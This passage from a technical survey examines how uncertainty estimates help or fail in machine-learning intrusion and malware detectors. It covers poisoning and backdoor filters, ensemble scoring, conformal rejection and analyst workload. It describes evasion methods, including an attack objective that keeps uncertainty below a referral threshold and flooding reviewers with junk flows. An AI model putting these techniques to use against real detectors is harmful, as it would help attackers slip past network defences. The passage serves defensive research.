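Averaging each metric over the two classes doesn't resolve the problem, because recall averaged over two equal classes equals accuracy, and here recall and accuracy differ. Averaging over repeated runs, devices or botnet families might explain it, but Taheri doesn't mention such averaging in the definitions. If precision and recall are right and the classes are balanced, the last column shows that the attack on N-BaIoT reduces the detectors roughly to guessing, and that the defence brings them back to 80% or more.

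The test sets are also too small to measure the low FPRs that Taheri says botnet detection requires. The N-BaIoT test set has about 32,600 samples. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule of 100 expected false alarms, the lowest FPR it can measure is about 0.3% if all samples are counted. If only benign samples are counted, the limit is 0.6% when they make up half the test set and about 5% when they make up 6% of it.

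There seems to be no published replication of the study.

### Why high loss and high uncertainty differ

Taheri's attack selects samples by their loss, while the defence filters them by uncertainty, so the defence relies on the two criteria picking out mostly the same samples. The table compares loss and uncertainty for a single network, using the log loss and entropy from the previous section.

| Score for "botnet" | Loss if labelled botnet | Loss if labelled benign | Entropy |
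|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.06 |

A botnet sample that the network scores at 0.01 has a very high loss, because the network is confidently wrong. Its entropy is only 0.06, so a filter based on entropy would keep it. The same filter would discard a sample scored at 0.5, whose loss is far lower.

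Entropy depends only on the network's output, not on the sample's label. If an attacker flips the label of an ordinary port scan, the flipped copy has the same entropy as a correctly labelled one. Loss also depends on the label, so it is a more natural way to look for mislabelled samples.

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes several methods that find samples on which different networks, or repeated runs of one network with dropout, disagree. These tend to be high-loss samples that are hard to learn. The methods aim to give them more weight because they often come from groups that the model handles badly, whereas a poisoning filter would delete them. In intrusion detection, the deleted samples could include the rarest real attacks, such as the web attack with only 27 flows in the repaired CIC-IDS-2017.

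Disagreement between networks can sometimes expose a confidently misjudged sample. If three networks score the botnet sample at 0.01 and two score it at 0.99, each network's entropy is still 0.06, but the mutual information is 0.62, close to its maximum of 0.69. This requires the networks to have learned different things about the sample. Random starting weights may be enough early in training. Later, every member of a deep ensemble has trained on the same labeled samples, and they may all have learned the poisoned ones.

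Backdoors are a particularly bad case for filtering by uncertainty. The trigger is simple and consistent, and a network that has learned it scores triggered flows as benign with high confidence. If all five members of an ensemble learned it, their entropy and disagreement would both be low, so a filter that keeps the least uncertain samples would keep the poisoned ones.

### Training each network on different data

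Disagreement is more informative if some networks are not trained on a poisoned sample. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies ensembles in which each network trains on a separate part of the data, so one flipped label can affect only one network. Suppose a botnet flow is wrongly labelled benign and one network in ten trains on it. If that network scores the flow at 0.01 and the other nine score it at 0.99, the mutual information is 0.29, compared with 0 if all ten had learned the wrong label.

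The design also makes it possible to prove a minimum number of labels that an attacker has to flip. If the ensemble votes eight to two that a flow is an attack, the attacker has to change at least three votes to reach a tie, which requires flipping at least one label in each of three parts of the data.

This works best when poison is scarce. Ten triggered flows spread over 250 networks leave at least 240 networks trained without the trigger. If poison makes up 10% of the data and is spread evenly, every network gets the same share, and they may all learn the same mistake.

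Splitting the data also hurts detection of rare attacks. If 27 flows of an attack were divided among 250 networks, at least 223 networks would be trained without any. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) reject certified defences for this field because the defences reduce accuracy too much when false alarms must be rare. They cite a result on photographs in which 250 partitions guaranteed half of the verdicts against only nine inserted or deleted training samples.

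*Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models* (Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) presents Nested Training, a filter without a formal guarantee. It trains classifiers on different subsets of the data and uses their disagreement to clean the training set. The paper's attack placed mislabelled samples very close to selected real ones and cut an intrusion detector's accuracy from 95% to less than 50%. An ensemble of ten support vector machines withstood poisoning of up to 30% of the data.

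This comes closest to a successful version of Taheri's idea, though with simpler classifiers and a different attack. *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies* (Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2022) reports a "very limited performance penalty", but Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues write that Nested Training takes a lot of computation and makes models worse. Three of the seven people who wrote that criticism also worked on the 2021 study.

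### Scoring samples with a model that has not learned them

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues built an alternative filter against the clean-label backdoors described above. They group the benign-labelled training samples by their most important features, since samples with the same trigger should end up together. They assume the largest group is clean and train a model on it and all the malicious samples. They then compute the model's loss on each remaining group, add the groups with the lowest loss to the training set, and repeat the process until the set contains 80% of the groups.

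This filter relies on high loss from a model that hasn't yet trained on the group being checked, because a model that had already learned the trigger would give samples containing it a low loss. The defender can then delete the leftover groups, or patch them by replacing their most important features with values from clean samples. The table shows results for a tree ensemble on CTU-13.

| Poisoned share | Trigger success, no defence | After deleting | FPR after deleting | After patching | FPR after patching |
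|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.21% | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 0.04% | 10.95% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 9.75% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% | 0.18% | 9.30% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 10.95% | 0.00% |

These results are much stronger than Taheri's, and the defender doesn't need to know the poisoned share. But after deletion, the FPR varies tenfold with no clear relation to the amount of poison, presumably because the filter sometimes removes unusual but genuine benign traffic. On 10 million benign samples, that range means 2,000 to 21,000 false alarms. The researchers add that an attacker who knew about the filter could spread the trigger over less important features so that the poisoned samples no longer group together, although the backdoor would probably work less often.

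The most direct evidence on where the scores should come from is a study of photographs. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied an attack that flips 3% of training labels without changing the images. They scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours had a different label, and varied only the network used to find those neighbours.

| Network that supplied the features | AUC for finding flipped labels |
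|---|---|
| Trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Trained elsewhere, without any of these labels | 0.967 |
| Trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The test was hardly better than guessing with the poisoned network. The last row is only a control, because a defender with correct labels wouldn't need the test. Uncertainty scores from networks trained on poisoned data may have the same weakness, although Dey and Islam didn't test them. Their remedy, a network trained without labels, transfers only partly to traffic. Flipped labels don't affect it, but a backdoor like Bachl and colleagues' changes the traffic itself.

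Dey and Islam also retrained the victim model after applying each filter, and found that the filter with the better AUC sometimes left the model more vulnerable. On one pair of classes, attacks succeeded 2.6 times as often after that filter as after the other. Taheri evaluates the defence by retraining, which is the right test, but does not report how well the filter found the poisoned data, or enough about false alarms to judge the retrained detector.

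A filter may also look better than it is if researchers test it on poisoned samples that are easy to spot. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) reports an ensemble that removed 95.6% of heavily altered malware samples from a stream of training data and kept 84.5% of the clean samples. If a tenth of the stream were poisoned, filtering at these rates would reduce the poisoned share to about 0.6%. But the lightest alterations lowered the detector's recall the most, to 86%, compared with about 93% for the other alterations. Part of this gap comes from a stricter alarm threshold, since the false positive rate was also lower (0.9% against about 2%).

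A detector that retrains regularly must learn the unfamiliar traffic that newly installed programs produce, or it will raise false alarms. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, point out that methods for spotting such changes may also select poisoned samples for the next round of training. But a filter that discards every uncertain sample prevents the detector from learning the new programs' traffic.

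Adding random noise to a sample and measuring how much the network's output changes may help separate poisoned samples from traffic produced by a new program. Noise can break the trigger in a poisoned sample, so the output should change most for poisoned samples, less for traffic from the new program, and least for familiar traffic. Preliminary results on network traffic and Android malware support this. The noise must be strong enough to break the trigger without also disturbing the classification of clean samples.

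## Using uncertainty while traffic is being judged

While a detector is running, the average score from a group of networks is better than the score from any one of them, even if nobody looks at how much they disagree. A defender can also use the disagreement as a second signal to shift the score, spot new kinds of attack, or decide which flows a person should check.

### Averaging and adjusting the score

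Nguyen and colleagues measured the first two effects on malware files. They used five existing feed-forward networks of the same design, each trained from a different random seed on 20 million files. At an FPR of 0.001%, a single network had an expected TPR of 69%, and averaging all five raised it to 80%. The share of malware missed therefore fell from 31% to 20%. Accuracy barely reflected this improvement, rising only from 98.56% to 98.81%.

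A likely reason is that a few unusual benign files determine the threshold when the permitted FPR is this low. One network may give such a file an extreme score because of chance variation in its training, but the other four will rarely do the same. If one network scores a benign file at 99.9% and the others score it at 60%, the average is 68%. The defender can then set a lower threshold and detect more malware.

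To use the disagreement as well, Nguyen and colleagues adjust each file's score:

```
adjusted score = ŷ + α₁ · u_epis + α₂ · u_alea
```

Here ŷ is the average probability of malware, u_epis is the mutual information and u_alea is the expected entropy. They fit the two α values on validation data:

1. Hold α₂ fixed and try a value of α₁ between −100 and 100.
2. Find the threshold that gives the target FPR, and record the TPR.
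3. Search for the α₁ with the highest TPR.
4. Do the same for α₂, and repeat until neither value changes.

The search works because an α near zero has almost no effect, while a very large α makes uncertainty outweigh the score.

Suppose five networks all score one file at 0.90, while four of them score another file at 0.99 and the fifth scores it at 0.54. Both files average 0.90, but the mutual information is 0 for the first and 0.14 for the second. With α₁ = −0.5 and α₂ = 0, the first file's score stays at 0.90 and the second's falls to 0.83. A threshold of 0.85 would then flag only the first file.

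With two classes, u_epis and u_alea add up to the entropy of ŷ, so the formula equals ŷ + α₂H(ŷ) + (α₁ − α₂)u_epis. The first two terms depend only on the average prediction ŷ, so any new information comes from the disagreement between predictions, which u_epis measures.

| Model | Target FPR | TPR before | TPR after | Actual FPR before | Actual FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks | 0.1% | 94.40% | 94.71% | 0.097% | 0.095% |
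| Five networks | 0.001% | 80.22% | 80.46% | 0.0004% | 0.0005% |
| Five tree ensembles | 0.1% | 52.64% | 53.18% | 0.149% | 0.109% |
| Five tree ensembles | 0.001% | 9.94% | 10.07% | 0.0004% | 0.0005% |

At the strictest target, the adjustment detected about 3,300 more of the 1.36 million malicious test files, while averaging had detected about 150,000 more. Some of those 3,300 extra detections may be due to a slightly looser threshold, because false alarms also rose from 12 to 15.

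The adjustment had a larger effect on the tree ensembles at a target FPR of 0.1%. TPR hardly changed, but the number of benign files flagged fell from about 4,230 to 3,080, much closer to the 2,834 allowed. A variant that uses exponentials of the two uncertainties met the target, with an FPR of 0.097% and a TPR of 53.43%. On the imagined network with 10 million daily flows, the same change in FPR would remove roughly 5,000 false alarms a day.

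The adjustment can also backfire when the underlying model is too weak. On a smaller collection, a logistic regression could not find any malware while meeting a target of 0.01%, so its plain threshold flagged nothing. After the adjustment, it flagged 86 of 100,000 benign files and only 10 of 100,000 malicious ones.

Across all the tests, the improvements were statistically significant but mostly small. None of the models was recurrent, and the files came from ordinary collections, so nobody had altered them to defeat the ensemble.

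### Recognising unfamiliar attacks

A detector should be more uncertain about an attack unlike any in its training data. In Nguyen and colleagues' smaller collection, 363 of the 200,000 test files belonged to malware families absent from the training data. Two of their three models gave most of these files relatively high uncertainty. The third, a logistic regression, mostly did not, probably because its versions are too simple to disagree much. This comparison of distributions doesn't measure how many files from new families a given threshold would catch.

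Talpini and colleagues tested the idea on NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a collection of network flow summaries with benign traffic and nine kinds of attack. They removed some kinds of attack from the training data. In the mildest test, they removed backdoors, ransomware and machine-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly relays traffic between two parties. In the hardest, they left only benign traffic and scans. They then measured how well each model's uncertainty separated the missing attacks from the known classes.

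The table shows five of the seven methods. The Bayesian network learns an average and a spread for every weight, then samples networks from them, much as SWAG does. The random forest measures disagreement among its 25 trees. EFC is a statistical model designed to recognise unfamiliar flows. The three middle columns give the average share of unfamiliar flows found as the FPR goes from 0 to 20%. Guessing would give 0.10. The last column gives the ordinary AUC, averaged over the three tests.

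| Method | 3 attacks removed | 6 removed | 8 removed | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian network | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Corrected Bayesian network | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| EFC | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.85 |

The ordinary network, whose only measure is the entropy of its own output, did worst in two of the three tests. The corrected Bayesian network is Talpini and colleagues' own design. It adds extra uncertainty to flows that lie far from the training data:

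```
extra = 0                            if d ≤ d*
extra = 2ε · [σ(d/d* − 1) − 1/2]     if d > d*
```

Here d is the distance between the flow and the centre of the training data in the network's last hidden layer, and ε is the highest possible entropy. The limit d* is the distance within which 99.5% of the validation flows fall. With seven known classes, ε is 1.95, so a flow at twice the limit gets 0.90 of extra uncertainty, and a flow at three times the limit gets 1.48. Adding this uncertainty made the Bayesian network better and more consistent. About 0.5% of familiar flows also lie beyond the limit, which would be 50,000 flows a day on the imagined network.

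In the hardest test, the forest found an average of 78% of unfamiliar flows at FPRs up to 20%, yet its AUC over all FPRs was only 0.797. Its ROC curve must therefore be almost flat at about 80%, which means that roughly a fifth of the unfamiliar flows had uncertainty as low as the most ordinary known traffic. That would happen if all 25 trees put each of those flows in the same known class with full confidence, in which case no uncertainty threshold could separate them from that traffic.

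Talpini and colleagues treat 20% as the highest acceptable FPR, which is two million flows a day on the imagined network. Their averages don't show performance at much lower rates, and a method with a score of 0.74 could in principle detect nothing until the FPR reached 5.2%. False positives here also include known attacks flagged as unfamiliar, and such an error is less of a problem for the defender than a false alarm on benign traffic.

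The scores also do not measure how many unfamiliar attacks would get through without the uncertainty check. If the classifier mistakes ransomware for a scan, it still raises an alarm. The uncertainty check adds a detection only when the classifier would have labelled the attack benign. The comparison includes neither a deep ensemble nor a recurrent network.

### Withholding judgement

A detector can withhold a verdict when it is uncertain, instead of raising an alarm. Talpini and colleagues let their models reject the least certain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. As the models rejected more predictions, accuracy at first rose for all of them. When only the most certain predictions were left, accuracy kept rising for the Bayesian networks and the forest but fell for the ordinary networks, which had been very confident about some of their mistakes.

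Their separate test of calibration is less convincing. They call all the models well calibrated because the average gap between confidence and accuracy is below 1, but a gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. If the forest's gap of 0.817 were correct, a model with 98% accuracy would be only about 17% confident on average. That is barely above 14%, the lowest confidence possible with seven classes, so the calculation probably contains an error.

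A method called conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee on when to withhold a verdict. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, added it to a decision tree and a random forest. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier, and set aside some labelled flows for calibration.
2. For each calibration flow, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
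3. Choose a permitted error rate r, and find the value q that a share 1 − r of these numbers do not exceed (with a small correction for the size of the calibration set).
4. For a new flow, list every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If new flows come from the same distribution as the calibration flows, the list contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − r. With q = 0.08, a flow that scores 95% for "malicious" gets only that label. A flow that scores 60% for one label and 40% for the other gets an empty list, so the detector rejects it and leaves it for further inspection.

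With two labels and q below 0.5, the list can never contain both, so the method amounts to rejecting every flow whose higher probability is below 1 − q. It gives a principled way to choose that cut-off, but it still relies on the classifier's own probability and shares its weaknesses on unfamiliar traffic.

Yumlembam and colleagues tested it on ISCX and ISOT, two public collections of botnet and normal traffic. They report that the detector rejected 41.80% of its wrong predictions on ISCX and 98.94% on ISOT. Their abstract gives the ISCX figure as 58.20%, but their detailed results show that this is the share the detector accepted. The accuracy they report for accepted flows, 94.02%, agrees with the detailed results.

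The next table works out the consequences from their counts. "After" covers only verdicts that the detector gives without review.

| | ISCX, decision tree | ISOT, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 41.80% | 98.94% |
| Correct predictions rejected | 8.72% | 6.91% |
| All flows rejected | 11.7% | 7.6% |
| Rejected flows that were correct | 68% | 90% |
| FPR before | 17.1% | 0.16% |
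| FPR after | 10.7% | 0.005% |
| Botnet flows detected before | 96.0% | 91.9% |
| Botnet flows detected after | 92.0% | 62.9% |

On ISOT, the method cut the false positive rate by a factor of about 30, and the detector confidently passed only 15 of nearly 34,000 botnet flows as benign. But it sent 37% of the botnet flows to review, and the published recall of 99.93% excludes those flows.

The chosen error rates were 17% for ISCX and 7.6% for ISOT. The correct label was accepted for 83.0% and 92.4% of all flows, almost exactly as guaranteed. The guarantee is weak here, however, because an empty list counts as an error, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many errors are confident mistakes rather than empty lists.

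Both classifiers were trained on many altered botnet flows, but these results come from the ordinary test sets, so they don't show whether the detector would reject a disguised attack. An attacker who alters traffic also breaks the condition that new flows come from the same distribution as the calibration flows.

### The cost of asking a person

Referring 1% of 10 million daily flows would create 100,000 reviews a day. The volunteers who judged simple simulated alarms took 21 seconds per alarm. At that pace, the reviews would take 583 hours a day, or 73 people working eight-hour shifts. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% would already produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, so the referrals would multiply the workload by more than ten.

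Conformal prediction would require even more reviews. It rejected 5.2% of benign flows on ISOT and 20.4% on ISCX, which would produce between half a million and two million reviews a day on the imagined network. A team that can handle 1,000 referrals a day would have to limit them to 0.01% of flows, which again requires a threshold in the extreme tail, where estimates are least reliable.

The labels from reviews can also train the next version of the detector. When Talpini and colleagues chose samples with high mutual information for labelling, the Bayesian network reached its full performance with about 11% of the training data, which was still about 1.1 million flows. Choosing by total uncertainty or at random worked less well. The random forest needed only about 10%, even with random choices, so the benefit of selective labelling depends on the model.

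A defender can also send uncertain cases to slower software first. Nguyen and colleagues suggest running uncertain files through more computationally intensive malware analysis. For network traffic, an even simpler option is for a recurrent detector to wait for more packets. Withholding a verdict for the first few packets, when the LSTM of Hartl and colleagues is least confident, would take no analyst time, but it would lose some of the early warning and wouldn't help with flows that end after one or two packets.

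### An attacker who knows about the check

All these uses assume that uncertainty stays high when the verdict is wrong. An attacker who knows about the check can search for a disguise that gets a benign verdict and low uncertainty together. The Carlini-Wagner objective needs only one more term:

```
d(X, X̃) + κ · max(Z(X̃), δ) + μ · max(U(X̃) − τ, 0)
```

As before, d is the size of the change and Z is the logit, but Z is calculated from the ensemble's average probability. U is the uncertainty, τ is the level above which the defender refers a flow, and μ is the weight given to staying below that level. The last term is zero when U is no higher than τ. Entropy, mutual information and variance are all differentiable, so a white-box attacker can follow their gradients as easily as the gradient of the score.

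With two classes, the attacker may not need the extra term, because pushing the score far enough down also lowers every uncertainty measure. For example, if the average score is 1%, the predictive entropy is 0.056, and the mutual information can't exceed that.

The check makes evasion harder because lowering an attack's score from 99% to 1% takes twice the drop in the logit that lowering it to 50% does. Hartl and colleagues stopped their search at a logit of −0.2, where the entropy is close to its maximum, so their success rate of about 80% could be too high for a detector that also refers uncertain flows. The size of any overestimate depends on how many flows the attacker could push further with acceptable padding and delays.

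Disagreement among the ensemble's members can reveal adversarial traffic crafted to fool one network, but not traffic that fools them all. The members have the same design and training data, so they often share weaknesses. A white-box attacker can also average the gradients of all five networks and use the result to search for traffic that fools every one.

Yumlembam and colleagues computed disguises on a neural network by changing one feature at a time, then tried them on tree models, and found that transfer varied widely. On ISCX, changes to the time-to-live counter fooled the network every time and the decision tree about half the time. Carlini-Wagner changes to the flow's duration left the tree's error rate near its usual 3.4%. On ISOT, changes to the hop count, the number of routers a packet crosses, fooled the network in 99% of cases and the random forest in 93%. A network and a tree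 model would therefore disagree about many of the time-to-live disguises but few of the hop-count ones.

Adjusting the score for uncertainty can even help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues explain their improvement by saying that a model's output deserves less trust when uncertainty is high, especially at a low target FPR. A negative α₁ in the formula applies this idea by lowering the score of any file or flow on which the networks disagree. This removes false alarms on unusual benign traffic, but it also lets an attacker lower the score of malicious traffic by making the networks disagree.

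In the earlier example, four networks are at 99% and the threshold is 0.85. Without the adjustment, the attacker has to bring the fifth network down to 29% to evade detection. With α₁ = −0.5, 59% is low enough. A defender who expects evasion might prefer to raise the score when networks disagree, but that would flag more of the unusual benign traffic.

### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Some attacks change a model's uncertainty without changing its verdict. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, trace the idea to Galil and El-Yaniv, who raised a model's uncertainty on its correct predictions and lowered it on its mistakes. They did this without changing any label, so that a user would not notice. Zeng and colleagues later made unfamiliar inputs look familiar.

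Ledda and colleagues divide these attacks into two basic types. An over-confidence attack lowers the uncertainty so that the system accepts an input it should have referred. An under-confidence attack raises it so that the system refers inputs needlessly. They call the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can reach the uncertainty span, and a wide span means that the attacker has a lot of control.

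An attacker could easily overwhelm a review team by raising uncertainty. If analysts can handle 1,000 referrals a day, 10,000 junk flows on which the networks disagree would hide any real attack among them. Like the fake attacks that Stick generated, the junk flows wouldn't need to work as attacks. The defender could refer only the most uncertain flows, but the attacker's junk might then fill the queue.

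Ledda and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training already provides some protection. Suppose a share z of identical inputs belong to class A. Ordinary training leads a classifier to output z. If an attacker can shift the output by β in either direction, they calculate that adversarial training leads instead to

```
z − β(2z − 1)
```

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the output is 0.82, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. The trained network is, by design, less confident than the data alone would justify.

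They conclude that a network that is hard to push to the decision boundary is also hard to make very uncertain, because with two classes entropy is highest at that boundary. They also conclude that an attacker must lower the entropy more to reach any fixed level, because the network starts with higher entropy.

The second conclusion is weaker for a defender who limits the number of referrals. If adversarial training raises the entropy of all traffic, the defender must also raise the referral threshold to keep the number of referrals the same. The attacker then doesn't have to change a flow's entropy as much. The defence therefore depends on how far an attacker can move a flow's entropy relative to that of ordinary traffic.

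Their experiments cover 23 image classifiers, all with adversarial training. Without one result that they mark as unreliable, the average span was 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy on a dataset with ten classes, and 20% to 33% on one with a thousand. The unreliable result was the best one, but it came from a model known to hide its gradients, so the search may have missed existing attacks, as probably happened with the CANdito detector for cars.

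The only direct comparison with an undefended model involves networks that label every pixel of an image. The average span was 2.64 out of a maximum of 3.04 for the undefended network, and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one. The two networks also have different designs, so adversarial training may not explain all of the difference.

Ledda and colleagues also tried to disguise unfamiliar images as familiar ones. They mixed 800 images from new classes into 8,000 ordinary test images and altered only the new ones. Before the attack, the entropy of six adversarially trained networks separated the two groups with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.84. Afterwards, five of the networks had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.68. The sixth network's AUC fell to 0.35, which means it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar images than the familiar ones. Ledda and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of robustness,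 because earlier attacks had made undefended models more certain about the unfamiliar inputs than about any familiar one. A defender who relies on uncertainty to find new attacks would still lose most of the benefit.

These experiments measure the entropy of single neural networks, so they don't show whether adversarial training also protects the mutual information of an ensemble. They also let the attacker change every pixel slightly, whereas an attacker who can only lengthen packets and pauses has fewer options but can make each change much larger.

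None of these four studies tests an attack on the uncertainty estimate of a recurrent traffic detector, where the timing of the uncertainty check would matter. If the defender checks after every packet, the attacker has to keep uncertainty low throughout the flow, which should be harder than keeping it low only at the end. But uncertainty is also high during the first packets of ordinary flows, so the defender would have to allow more of it there to avoid referring nearly every flow. Hartl and colleagues found that changes to those same early packets have the most effect on the verdict.
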